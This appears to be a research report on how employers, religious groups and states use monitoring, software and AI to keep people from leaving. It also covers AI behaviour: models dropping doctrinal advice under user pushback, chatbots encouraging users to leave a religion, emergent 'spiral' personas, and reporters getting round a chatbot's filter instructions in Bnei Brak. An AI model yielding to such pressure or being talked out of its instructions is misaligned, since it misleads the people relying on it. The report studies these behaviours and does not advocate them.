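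Monitoring makes jobs slightly worse on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples. Electronic monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation between people in either. It had almost no correlation with performance. Performance targets may make the harm worse, and laboratory studies probably understate it. The analysis did not cover quitting, so it provides only indirect evidence of a link between monitoring and departures.

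KeAi's *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers' turnover intention in China* (2026) reports that restrictive rules and tracking increased gig workers' intention to quit, because they felt unfairly deprived. Standardized guidance on how to do the job reduced it. Workers may therefore object less to instructions from software than to its grading and restrictions. However, many people who intend to quit never do.

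The evidence on schedules is stronger because researchers recorded who actually left. *Uncertain Time* (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2019) followed workers in American shops and restaurants for an average of seven months, during which 30% left their jobs. The table shows turnover after adjusting for pay, hours, age and other differences.

| Schedule | Left the job | Comparison group | Left the job |
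|---|---:|---|---:|
| A cancelled shift in the past month | 41% | No cancelled shift | 27% |
| An on-call shift in the past month | 34% | No on-call shift | 27% |
| Three days' notice or less | 37% | Two weeks' notice or more | 24% |

Nearly nine in ten of those who left said they had quit. Some of these may really have been dismissals, because an employer can assign a worker no hours and wait for her to resign. The published version, which draws on 1,827 workers, reported a narrower finding, that instability predicted turnover only among the third or so of workers with relatively unstable schedules (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2022). Job dissatisfaction explained almost half of the link, and conflict with family life explained another quarter.

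People who take jobs with erratic hours might be more likely to leave any job, so high turnover in these jobs may not be caused by the hours. *I Quit* (Bergman, David and Song, 2023) addresses this problem by studying schedule changes at a large American home health agency. When nurses took paid days off, their colleagues' schedules changed for reasons unrelated to the colleagues' own plans. Thirty days of high volatility in a year raised the average nurse's probability of quitting that year by 20%. *Demand fluctuations, precarious incomes, and employee turnover* (Kesavan and Kuhnen) uses changes in customer traffic in a similar way, and finds that lower and more volatile incomes caused retail workers to leave without improving revenue.

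However, stable schedules did not change overall retention in an experiment at the clothing chain Gap, according to Soon's *Who Quits When Schedules Get Stable?*. But the average tenure of people who quit fell by 10.8 months from a base of 25.5 months, which suggests that the stores kept more of their experienced staff.

These studies measured the effects of schedules, whether a manager or a program wrote them. Software makes it easier to match staffing to demand hour by hour, so it could spread the kind of scheduling that makes people leave. But employers could also use it to give everyone two weeks' notice of their shifts.

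### What warehouse turnover shows

Amazon's warehouses combine close monitoring with very high turnover. A leaked memo put annual attrition at 123% in 2019 and 159% in 2020, according to Fortune (2022), compared with 46% and 59% in American transport and warehousing generally. The National Employment Law Project's *Amazon's Disposable Workers* found that warehouse turnover exceeded 100% in Californian counties with Amazon centres in 2017. It had been 38.1% in 2011, the year before the first centre opened in the state, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Some Amazon teams warned that the company could run out of people to hire, partly because workers quit or lost their jobs so quickly, according to Fortune (2025).

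These figures cannot isolate the effect of software because they include fired workers, and Amazon's warehouses differ from others in many ways besides monitoring. Turnover also rose in 2020, even though Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements during the pandemic. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* mentions this pause.

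Amazon may not have wanted people to stay for long. Fortune's 2022 article describes a system designed for turnover, which the company used to keep workers motivated and flexible. A worker in Indiana told the Senate committee that the aim was to "get you in, wear you out, get you out".

A workplace can have a turnover rate above 100% even when many of its workers stay all year. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 jobs. The same 700 people hold 700 of them all year, while each of the other 300 jobs changes hands five times. That makes 1,500 departures, or 150% turnover. Some of the 700 may stay because they like the work, and others because they cannot afford to leave.

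### What can hold a worker in

Unstable hours can make it harder to prepare to leave a job. *Expanding the employment quality framework*, an interview study of young Black adults, found that late and changing schedules made it difficult to plan childcare, study or other paid work. An on-call worker must keep a day free without knowing whether she will be paid for it, which leaves her less time for job interviews and less chance to save. Yet some interviewees were so frustrated with their hours that they quit without another job.

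In the 2019 analysis by Choper and colleagues, people who had left a job because of their schedule earned $154 a week less at follow-up than people who had stayed. That figure counts anyone without work as earning nothing. A worker who cannot get by for a few weeks without pay may stay in a job that her colleagues quit.

Ratings create a different cost of switching because a driver usually can't take hers to a rival platform. Suppose a high rating brings her jobs worth an extra $2 an hour, and she would need 500 hours to build a similar rating elsewhere. Switching then costs her $1,000. She can reduce the loss by working for both platforms while she builds the second rating, if she has time.

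An employer that uses a flight-risk model to target retention offers also learns who will probably stay without a raise. A worker might get a low score because she is content, or because a debt or a visa prevents her from leaving. Retention offers could therefore go mainly to people who already have good alternatives. This is an inference from how the models work, since employers rarely publish how they use the scores.

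*Shared Hardships Strengthen Bonds* (2024) presents evidence that clearly harmful events can increase employee retention and commitment. If the effect comes from friendships among colleagues, software that keeps moving people between stations might weaken it.

Contracts can hold workers in without any software. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining a rival for a set period. Amazon made even temporary warehouse workers sign 18-month clauses until 2015, when The Verge reported on them and the company dropped them for hourly staff. A training-repayment clause makes a worker repay the cost of her training if she leaves early. A dog groomer who sued the American chain PetSmart in 2022 said it had tried to collect $5,500 from her under such a clause. Monitoring could make these contracts easier to enforce, for example by alerting an employer when a former worker's online profile lists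 a rival as their employer.

Shared screening software could make it harder to find the next job. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, one applicant in 16 is rejected by all four. If they use the same algorithm and it always gives the same answer, half are rejected by all four. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The study found racial disparities and a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%. It does not show that employers exchange records of slow work or low ratings. If they did, a worker might fear that a bad score in one warehouse would hurt her chances of being hired at any other.

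### Free and tied workers

Suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker and her best alternative is worth 80. New software speeds up the work, which lowers the job's value to her to 70, so she leaves. A colleague values the job and the alternative the same way, but she would lose another 60 by resigning because her visa, her room and a recruitment debt all depend on the employer. Her alternative is therefore worth only 80 − 60 = 20, and she would stay until the job was worth less than that.

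The H-2A visa, which American farms use to hire seasonal workers from abroad, puts people in a similar position. It ties a worker to the employer who sponsored her, and that employer must provide free housing if she cannot return home each day. If she quits, she loses the housing and has to find another approved employer or leave the country.

A policy change in the United Arab Emirates shows how much such ties can matter. Before 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended generally needed the old employer's permission to move to a new one without leaving the country. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016) found that the earnings of migrants already in the country rose by about 10% when the government removed this requirement. More of them changed employers, but firms also kept more of their workers overall, because fewer migrants left the country. The migrants' bargaining position had improved, as Hirschman's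 account of exit and voice would predict.

Tied workers have more to lose from a low ranking, so software that would only annoy a free worker can frighten them. Company housing can also extend monitoring beyond working hours. A dormitory lock, for example, could record who went out on the evening of a union meeting. This removes some of the separation between work and home that distinguishes an ordinary warehouse from a total institution. However, the evidence on visas and on monitoring comes from different studies, so their combined effect is an inference.

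### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

Criminal groups run scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos and use force to keep workers from leaving. The workers defraud strangers online, often by feigning romance and then recommending a fake investment. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to carry out scams. Many had answered advertisements for ordinary office jobs. Others knew they would be running scams but not that they would be unable to leave.

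The compounds closely match Goffman's total institution, because people sleep, eat and work on one site under the managers' control. Amnesty International interviewed 58 survivors for a 2025 report on Cambodia. The report describes walls with barbed wire, surveillance cameras, and guards who carried electric shock batons and sometimes guns. Survivors of the compounds commonly report that managers took their passports, demanded large sums for their release, sold them to other compounds and beat them for missing targets.

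Most of this needs no AI:

| What holds people | Step of leaving that it blocks | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, walls and beatings | Getting away safely | Very little |
| Confiscated passports | Having the means | Nothing |
| Debts and ransoms | Having the means | Very little |
| Cameras and phone searches | Planning in private | Faster searches of footage and messages |
| Quotas and long hours | Having time to plan | Closer tracking of each person's work |

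The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has documented these operations using AI mainly against the people they defraud, for example to translate messages or fake a face on a video call. There is little public evidence that operators use AI to watch their own workers. They could easily do so, because the work consists largely of typed messages on equipment they control. At the lowest price calculated earlier, having AI read 15,000 words a day would cost less than a dollar a year for each worker. This might help operators find a worker who was asking for help, but they would still need guards to stop her.

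In February 2025, Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections to scam areas across its border with Myanmar. Armed groups in those areas then released about 7,000 people. Many of them waited for weeks in crowded camps because they lacked documents, transport or a government ready to collect them.

AI could eventually reduce fraud operations' demand for captive workers by writing the messages itself. It could also make each remaining worker more profitable and so more worth guarding. Which happens will depend on how much of the fraud still needs people, for example to speak on the phone or move money.

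### When the same tool does both

A management tool can affect a worker's decision in two ways. It can make her job worse, by an amount *m*, and it can make leaving harder, by an amount *h*. Let *J* be what the job was worth to her before, *A* her best alternative and *L* what she already stood to lose by leaving. She leaves if

*m* − *h* > *J* − *A* + *L*

The right side is how much worse the job can get before she goes. In the table, *J* is 100 throughout.

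| Situation | *A* | *L* | *m* | *h* | *m* − *h* | *J* − *A* + *L* | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Free worker, faster pace | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | Leaves |
| Free worker, erratic hours that block a job search | 80 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 | Stays |
| Free worker, faster pace, few other jobs | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Stays |
| Tied worker, faster pace | 80 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 80 | Stays |

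The turnover studies mostly describe the worker in the first row. In the second row, the tool itself helps trap the worker, because the same schedule that makes her unhappy uses up the time and money she needs to leave. In the last two rows, the software only makes the job worse, and a weak labour market or a visa keeps her there. A recession could therefore turn a warehouse that people leave quickly into one where they feel stuck, without any change to the software.

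An employer that struggles to replace people who quit has a reason to slow the pace of work or give more notice of shifts. If workers cannot leave, their employer loses little by ignoring their complaints, so the harshest uses of monitoring and automated scheduling may be where turnover is low.

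## How could religious and ideological groups use AI to keep members?

An employer controls a worker's hours and income, but a religious or ideological group may care more about what its members read and whom they confide in. Some groups already use software to supervise both, usually to keep out pornography or heresy. Whether the software also keeps people from leaving is a separate question.

### Accountability apps

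An accountability app reports what someone does on a phone or computer to another person, usually to help the user give up pornography. Covenant Eyes, one of the main American apps, takes at least one screenshot a minute, analyses it and slightly blurs it, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Use of App to Monitor Accused People and Their Families Raises Concerns* (2023). Covenant Eyes' *Porn Is a Human Problem* describes a second app that sends a feed of the user's activity to an "ally", such as a friend, spouse or pastor. Some accountability apps also log browsing, app use and keystrokes, Religion News Service reports.

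Many adults install monitoring apps willingly. *Christianity's dirty little secret* (Ross, 2026) describes a man who had tried many times to quit pornography. He credited his recovery to the app Ever Accountable and later went to work for the company. The founder of a church-linked ministry told Ross that many people find such software helpful, but that many of them also find ways around it.

Other users have less choice. Grant Hao-Wei Lin had to install the accountability app Covenant Eyes after he came out as gay to a leader at Gracepoint, a network of American college churches, according to ChurchLeaders' *Porn Accountability Platform Covenant Eyes Responds To Accusations of Violating Privacy*. The leader then sent him accusatory emails about pages that were not pornographic and that he hardly remembered viewing. Gracepoint also requires its volunteer staff to install one of two such apps.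 Covenant Eyes told reporters that its policy forbids monitoring people without their authorization, but that does little to protect someone who authorizes monitoring to keep his place in a church.

| Who decides to install the app | What removing it could cost the user |
|---|---|
| An adult who wants help | An awkward talk with the ally |
| A church, as a condition of serving | The role, and perhaps friends |
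| A parent, on a child's phone | Punishment at home, if the child can remove it at all |
| A court, for someone on bail or parole | Jail |

Leaders who want to keep members would find reports about doubt more useful than reports about pornography. All That's Interesting's *Churches Are Using Invasive 'Shameware'* (2022), which draws on an investigation by WIRED, mentions a pastor who confronted a user for reading about atheism on Wikipedia. A member who expects to be confronted may stop looking things up.

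The apps raise false alarms and miss activity they are meant to catch. Courts in at least five American states have used Covenant Eyes, yet a law professor quoted by the Equal Justice Initiative said nobody knows its error rate. Someone who uses a screen for four hours a day generates 240 screenshots, or 7,200 a month. If the software wrongly flags even one in a thousand, the ally receives about seven false reports a month. Covenant Eyes also recorded none of the crimes that Josh Duggar, a former reality television star, committed on a second operating system he had put on his computer, OnlySky reports. On iPhones, its screenshots cover only the Safari browser, according to Tech Lockdown, which promotes alternatives.

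Nobody appears to have measured whether people who use these apps are more or less likely to leave their church.

### Filtered phones

Haredi Jews, who interpret Jewish law strictly, have created their own filtered phones. In Israel, a Rabbinical Committee for Communications works with phone companies to supply "kosher" phones that have no internet, text messages, video or camera. INSS's *Haredi Society and the Internet* explains that these phones have numbers with a recognizable prefix and cannot make calls to or receive calls from numbers the committee has blocked. People who need the internet for work can get a phone limited to email, WhatsApp and approved sites.

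A Haredi adult can legally buy a phone that isn't kosher, but everyone she calls can tell from its number. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a 2022 opinion piece, reports that 84% of Haredi adults have kosher phones. It says that Haredi schools refuse the children of people with other numbers, and that their marriage prospects suffer. Kosher subscribers also could not keep their numbers if they switched service, and the High Court suspended a reform that would have let them do so.

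INSS argues that most Haredim follow the rules willingly. About 78% of their home internet connections were filtered, and 85% of Haredim avoided social media. The share with internet on their phones doubled from 15% to 30% after leading rabbis permitted filtered devices in 2014. But these figures don't separate consent from pressure, because a mother whose child could lose a school place can't easily show what she would prefer. Some Haredim may also be quietly evading the rules. If 84% of adults have a kosher phone and 30% have a phone with internet, at least 14% are in both groups. Some may have a kosher number on a filtered smartphone, and others may carry a second phone. This overlap is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sources and years.

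The blocks can also cut members off from help. In 2026 The Jerusalem Post, citing Army Radio, reported that people with kosher lines could not call tens of thousands of numbers, including a suicide prevention hotline and the Child Welfare Council. The paper said an earlier government reform had forbidden the committee to block welfare services. One phone company named in the report said the committee alone chooses what to block.

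Filters have not stopped people from leaving. A study cited in The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'* estimated that Israel had about 53,400 former Haredim aged 20 to 64 in 2017, and that more were leaving. The estimate does not show how many would have left without the filters.

### Chatbots that teach a doctrine

Anyone can already talk to a chatbot that claims to speak for a religion. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* lists Text with Jesus, Norbu AI (Buddhist) and Brother Junaid (Muslim), among others. People choose to use these apps and can delete them.

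A group that wants its own version of an AI model may not need to train one, because it can write its doctrine into the model's instructions. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They wrote 555 moral dilemmas from eight traditions, seven religious and one secular, and put them to five models. A simulated user asked for advice, then pushed back to get the answer he wanted. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would say). Each model was tested without being told the user's faith, with one line identifying him as a practising believer, and with a one-page guide to the tradition.

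| Model | Faith not stated | One line | One-page guide | Change after pushback, with guide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 | −0.01 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 | −0.15 |

In one case, a Catholic whose father was dying of cancer had to decide, as his medical proxy, about an assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had received only the one line and no guide, first gave advice that matched Catholic teaching. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it did, and the score fell from +1 to −1. Models given a guide yielded to such requests much less often.

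A single page was therefore enough to keep most of these models' answers consistent with a doctrine under pressure. Qwen3-235B, the kind of open-weight model an isolated group could run itself, did worst, though newer open-weight models may do better. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) separately tested 14 models on Christian questions and found that structured instructions improved every model's performance.

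Neither test shows that such a chatbot keeps anyone in a religion. Both scored answers to invented users, and the guides in *FaithfulBench* came from widely respected texts. Commercial models might refuse a leader's instruction to tell members that their relatives are satanic.

### Why religious leaders restrict AI

An ordinary chatbot that knows nothing about the user tends to give secular advice. When Kadous and colleagues read low-scoring answers, they found models treating guilt as something to relieve, vows as open to renegotiation, and distance as a reasonable response to difficult parents. Many therapists would say the same, but the leaders of a strict group could see it as encouragement to leave.

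*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 20 models tested discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving them. In each test, a simulated user said he had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another. The tests covered every ordered pairing of 14 religions and positions such as atheism. The odds that a response encouraged leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a simulated Jewish user that the organization had "high-control religious group characteristics". The study did not measure whether such answers change what people do.

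Several Haredi leaders have banned or restricted AI. Rabbis in New York banned it in 2023, partly because they feared it would replace the custom of asking one's rabbi questions, according to Ynet's *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'*. The Gur Hasidic dynasty forbids any dialogue with AI, even for work, but allows supervised tools that only produce outputs such as images, Israel National News reports. The Karlin-Stolin community bars teenagers from using AI by themselves but lets adults look up specific information they need, according to Israel National News.

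In May 2026, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim told followers to report anyone with a connection to AI to the administration of their institution. "If he does not say anything, he bears the sin," he said, according to Israel National News. This rule can be enforced without software because it relies on informers, as the Cistercian abbess did.

Haredim disagree about AI. In January 2026, rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against it, according to Keene in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the idea and argued that AI has kosher uses. Keene notes that in 2012 leaders had also wanted to ban the internet entirely, but they settled for filters because so many people needed it for work. Some religious authorities accept AI but want to limit its role. Rabbi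 Aharon Harel uses it almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law, according to Amar (2026) in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*.

Enforcement is difficult because, as the Lakewood rabbis had learned, people can reach AI by calling or texting a phone number, even from a phone without internet. According to Israel National News, Israel's rabbinical committee can block such numbers, but the United States has no equivalent body. Phone makers have responded by adding built-in blocks to their phones. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a bulletin for Orthodox educators, told schools that blocking a short list of numbers would solve most of the problem. A month earlier, Let's Talk Tech had warned that some students were delaying updates to one phone model to keep a loophole open.

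Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested the strict filter at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel. The filter works partly by inserting instructions into the chatbot, and the reporters got past these within minutes. The chatbot discussed arguments against the existence of God and told a supposed student who was attracted to men how to find support groups. Tighter filters can also lead people to remove them. A Haredi man told Spiriton that friends had removed theirs because they made AI useless for work.

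Spiriton also interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who had left an insular Hasidic community about a year earlier. She had grown up believing that the outside world and the organizations that help people leave were monstrous. She first asked a chatbot about daily life, and later about jobs, how to tell her parents she was leaving, and whether she was allowed to be angry with them. She said she could not imagine having gone through it without AI. It helped her learn about the outside world and plan in private, which are two of the steps of leaving. But she was already thinking of leaving before she used it, and her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, so she might have left anyway.

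### Does going online make people leave?

Research on internet use suggests that outside information may weaken a group's hold on its members. McClure (2015) analysed a 2010 survey of American adults and found that people who used the internet more were more likely to have no religious affiliation and less likely to believe that only one religion is true. Watching television was instead associated with lower religious attendance, perhaps because it takes up time. In another American dataset, described by Winston, people who spent a few hours a week online were 2% less likely to claim a religion than people who spent none. For those online more than seven hours a week, the gap widened by another three percentage points.

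These are correlations among the general public, and people who already doubt may go online to look for others like them. Some people start using the internet only after they have left. The Jerusalem Post's *What effects does first exposure to social media have* describes a study of former Haredim who were using social media for the first time. A community can also stay mostly intact as its members' internet use grows, as the Haredi community has. Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) reports that about 80% of the 795 Haredim surveyed that year used the internet in their daily lives.

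Going online can also change what people believe without making them leave. *Hidden Heretics*, a 2020 book by the anthropologist Ayala Fader, describes ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York who had lost their faith but went on practising in public, often for the sake of their children and marriages. They found information online and met one another through blogs and messaging groups, but they could still lose custody of their children and their livelihoods if they left.

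Online networks of former members can help with some of those later steps. Former Jehovah's Witnesses and former Latter-day Saints run large forums on Reddit, where a member can anonymously compare experiences and ask strangers how they managed. Secular movements have such forums too, and *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examines one of them, r/exredpill, which is for people leaving online movements hostile to women. The researchers used a language model to check whether newcomers still voiced the old ideology, since a recovery forum can attract people who come to argue. An accountability app would report a visit to any of these forums.

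### Groups that live online

Some groups have formed around chatbots themselves. In the 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described people whose chatbots, most often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had begun to speak as mystical personas focused on spirals and consciousness. Users posted the personas' writings on Reddit and Discord, along with prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots.

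These communities were loose, with no shared housing or money, and a member could leave by closing a browser tab. Giving up the chatbot may be harder than giving up the group. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A group can suddenly lose access to a company's model, but it can keep using an open-weight model for as long as it has a computer to run it.

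Online groups with human leaders can be more demanding. Twin Flames Universe, an American group that sells courses on finding a destined partner, operates largely through video calls and Facebook. Former members have told journalists that its coaches pressed them to cut off relatives, which the group disputes. A member who cuts off her relatives has fewer people to go back to if she leaves, even though she never lived with the group.

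Online groups should still be easier to leave than residential ones in several ways. A member keeps her own home and usually her own income, and nobody can physically stop her from leaving. The British student in Shincheonji got her chance to leave when the pandemic moved the group online. That is one case, and nobody seems to have compared exit rates between equally strict online and residential groups.

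### A residential group with one assistant

Suppose 150 people live on a remote farm and share an AI assistant that runs on the group's own computer. It teaches the children, hears confessions and assigns chores. No published account describes such a group, but most parts of this arrangement exist separately.

| Use | What researchers or reporters have observed | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
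| Lessons | A short guide keeps most tested chatbots close to a doctrine | Children taught this way would be less likely to leave |
| Confession | Church leaders have confronted members over app reports | Members would confide in a machine that informs on them |
| Chores | Warehouse software assigns tasks and times them | Leaders would use the rota to separate friends |
| Combined records | Governments have linked separate databases | The assistant could tell who was about to leave |

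Combining these uses would matter more than any single one. A woman might confess on Monday that she and a friend have been wondering about life in the city. On Tuesday the rota could put the friend in a different field, and on Wednesday the woman's daughter could have a lesson about what happens to families who leave. This would be Goffman's looping, with a single system holding the records from every part of her day.

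The woman would probably stop confessing anything important, like other people who know they are being watched. The leaders could respond by having the assistant listen in the kitchen and the dormitories. This would catch more, but it would also make it harder for anyone to believe that confession was for their own good. Members who had joined for honest fellowship might be the first to leave.

The assistant could also weaken the leaders. Members who take their questions to it have less reason to ask the elders, and the New York rabbis feared this effect from ordinary chatbots. Whoever maintains the computer can read the confessions and change the assistant's instructions. A teenager might also get the assistant to break its rules, as the reporters did in Bnei Brak. A model with no internet connection could give him only information from its training, but that would still include a great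 deal about the outside world unless the group had found a way to remove it.

An adult who joined at 30 has used other chatbots and can recognize when the group's AI assistant leaves something out, but a child who has used only that assistant since she learned to speak has nothing to compare it with. She also never agreed to use it. If children like her grew up to run the group, they might not think of the assistant as a means of control.

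## How do states use surveillance to stop people leaving?

According to V-Dem, a project that scores countries' political systems, 79% of contemporary autocracies place at least some limits on their citizens' freedom to travel abroad, compared with 4% of democracies (cited in Lueders, 2025, *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*). Those limits range from denying a few critics a passport to shooting people at the border.

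Unlike a sect or an employer, a state issues passports, guards the border and can jail people for trying to leave. It can also ban a whole category of people from travelling, so it doesn't need to predict which of them want to leave. East Germany required exit visas, which meant that discontented citizens identified themselves by applying.

### Xinjiang

In 2016, the year before the mass detentions of 2017, police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, made residents hand in their passports. Anyone who wanted to travel had to ask for permission. In one prefecture, applicants for travel papers also had to provide a DNA sample, fingerprints and a voice recording.

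The region's main data platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, flags people for police to question. It combines biometric and phone data with less obvious sources, such as electricity use and databases of second-hand cars, according to Sania and colleagues. Officials can also enter a resident's religious activities, such as donating to a mosque. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or had left their registered area without permission.

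A leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 shows how officials acted on the platform's alerts. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In total, they locked up about two-thirds of those flagged. An employer could hardly act so readily on such crude suspicions, but these officials had camps and faced no independent courts.

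The software selected targets and tracked movement, but older methods did more to keep people in the country. Without a passport, a Uyghur could not board a flight abroad, whatever data the platform held on him. Police could also punish his relatives. As in the earlier example of the member's sister, such a threat can deter even someone who would probably get away.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2025 that the authorities had eased restrictions to let some Uyghurs travel abroad, but limited how long they could stay and whom they could contact. Relatives who remain in Xinjiang give these travellers a strong reason to return.

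A few people got out even at the height of the detentions. Sayragul Sauytbay, an ethnic Kazakh whose husband and children had already moved to Kazakhstan, crossed the border in 2018 after the authorities took her passport. Her escape also depended on Kazakhstan, where a court convicted her of crossing illegally but did not deport her, and on Sweden, which later gave her asylum.

### Facial recognition and protest

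The best quantitative evidence on AI and autocratic control concerns protest rather than travel. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese authorities prevent unrest. It combined records of local unrest with government purchasing contracts and software registrations. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million contracts.

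Police buy more cameras where they expect unrest, so simply comparing cities would be misleading, as it would have been with the Stasi's informers. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but does not depend on what the police have bought. They tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police had already acquired more facial recognition.

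If weather that encourages protest added ten protests in a city with little facial recognition but six in a city with a lot, the difference of four would be a sign that the technology suppresses protest. The study found that weather had a smaller effect where police had more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference, which counts against the idea that these places were calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

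Unrest also led police to buy more facial recognition, with the largest rise in the quarter after an episode. The agencies that bought more of it later hired fewer police officers, and their remaining recruitment shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI reduces the number of people needed for surveillance, a need that severely constrained the Stasi.

The suppliers benefited too. A firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, within two years of its first contract with police in a place that had recently seen unrest. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments may be able to buy products that the Chinese police helped to pay for.

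Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data on unrest come from news reports, so places where officials were better at suppressing news could look calmer than they were. Their study is also about protest, and there seems to be no comparable study of whether facial recognition stops people from leaving a country.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who neither protest nor leave. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that Chinese local governments with digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. If it spends less on them, more people may want to leave, and the government then has to rely more on border controls to stop them.

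### Automatic travel bans

Russia's draft register shows how a state can block exit with an ordinary database. When President Putin announced a partial mobilization in September 2022, more than 200,000 Russians entered Kazakhstan in about two weeks. Recruitment officers generally had to hand a man his summons in person, so he could avoid it by not opening the door. A law passed in April 2023 removed that loophole:

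1. Officials combine tax, medical, education and other records into one register of people liable for military service.
2. A recruitment office posts a summons in the register.
3. The summons counts as delivered after seven days, even if the man never reads it.
4. Once it counts as delivered, he may not leave the country.
5. If he still does not report within 20 days of the date he was given, he also loses the right to drive, take out a loan or register property.

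A border guard then only has to look up a man's name. The system doesn't need to predict whether the man plans to flee, so it avoids the false alarms that flight-risk models produce. But the records may be wrong. In 2022 recruitment offices called up men who should have been exempt. An automatic ban could stop such a man at the airport before he could object.

Officials began testing the register in three regions in 2024 but missed their target of a full launch in January 2025. It works only where someone checks documents, and Russia has traditionally had no routine passport checks on its land border with Belarus. There are no reliable figures on how many people it has stopped.

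Inside the country, authorities can use facial recognition to find men who ignore a military summons. Moscow's recruitment office said in 2023 that it would use the city's cameras for this. Sania and colleagues describe police similarly using the metro's payment system to arrest former protesters before public holidays, even though no new protest had begun.

People can sometimes use a digital permit system to escape the person who controls it. Saudi Arabia's government app, Absher, let men approve or refuse foreign travel for the women under their guardianship and receive a text message when one of them used her passport. Some women took their guardian's phone, gave themselves permission and left. In 2019 the government allowed women over 21 to travel without a guardian's consent.

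### Inside North Korea

North Korea relies more on people than on software. The Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) cites estimates that one in 20 North Koreans takes part in surveillance, compared with about one in 75 in East Germany. Neighbourhood leaders notice if a family has more visitors than usual or turns off its lights at a different time. Everyone must also attend weekly self-criticism sessions, according to the UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025).

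Geography makes leaving harder for most North Koreans. Troops and landmines close off the border with South Korea, so people generally leave through China, but they need a permit even to travel to another province. According to South Korea's Ministry of Unification, 76% of the North Koreans who have settled in the South were born in two northern provinces on the Chinese border, and fewer than 3% were born in the capital, Pyongyang.

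Phones help the North Korean government control what people learn about life outside the country. Between half and four-fifths of the population may have had one by 2022, but hardly anyone can use the internet. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) describes a phone that takes a screenshot every five minutes for officials to review and replaces popular South Korean words with approved ones. Covenant Eyes, an American accountability app, takes screenshots at least once a minute, but its users do not risk prison or execution for what they watch, as North Koreans do.

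North Koreans still watch banned material despite these controls. Gyuri Kang, who escaped by boat in 2023 with her mother and aunt, had watched South Korean dramas smuggled in on USB sticks. She told AFP in *En Corée du Nord, un effondrement des défections vers le Sud* (2026) that she found them more believable than state propaganda.

Power shortages limit what the North Korean government can do with cameras. Escapees from rural areas told the Stimson Center that they had gone months without electricity, and even Pyongyang had only a few hours a day. The Center expects digital surveillance to add to the network of informers rather than replace it.

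Bribery is an important way out of North Korea, and cameras could close it off. North Koreans have long paid officials to ignore a missing permit or a banned film, and border guards to let them cross. A guard may refuse the money if he knows a camera is recording him, so cameras could help prevent escapes even if they never identify anyone planning one.

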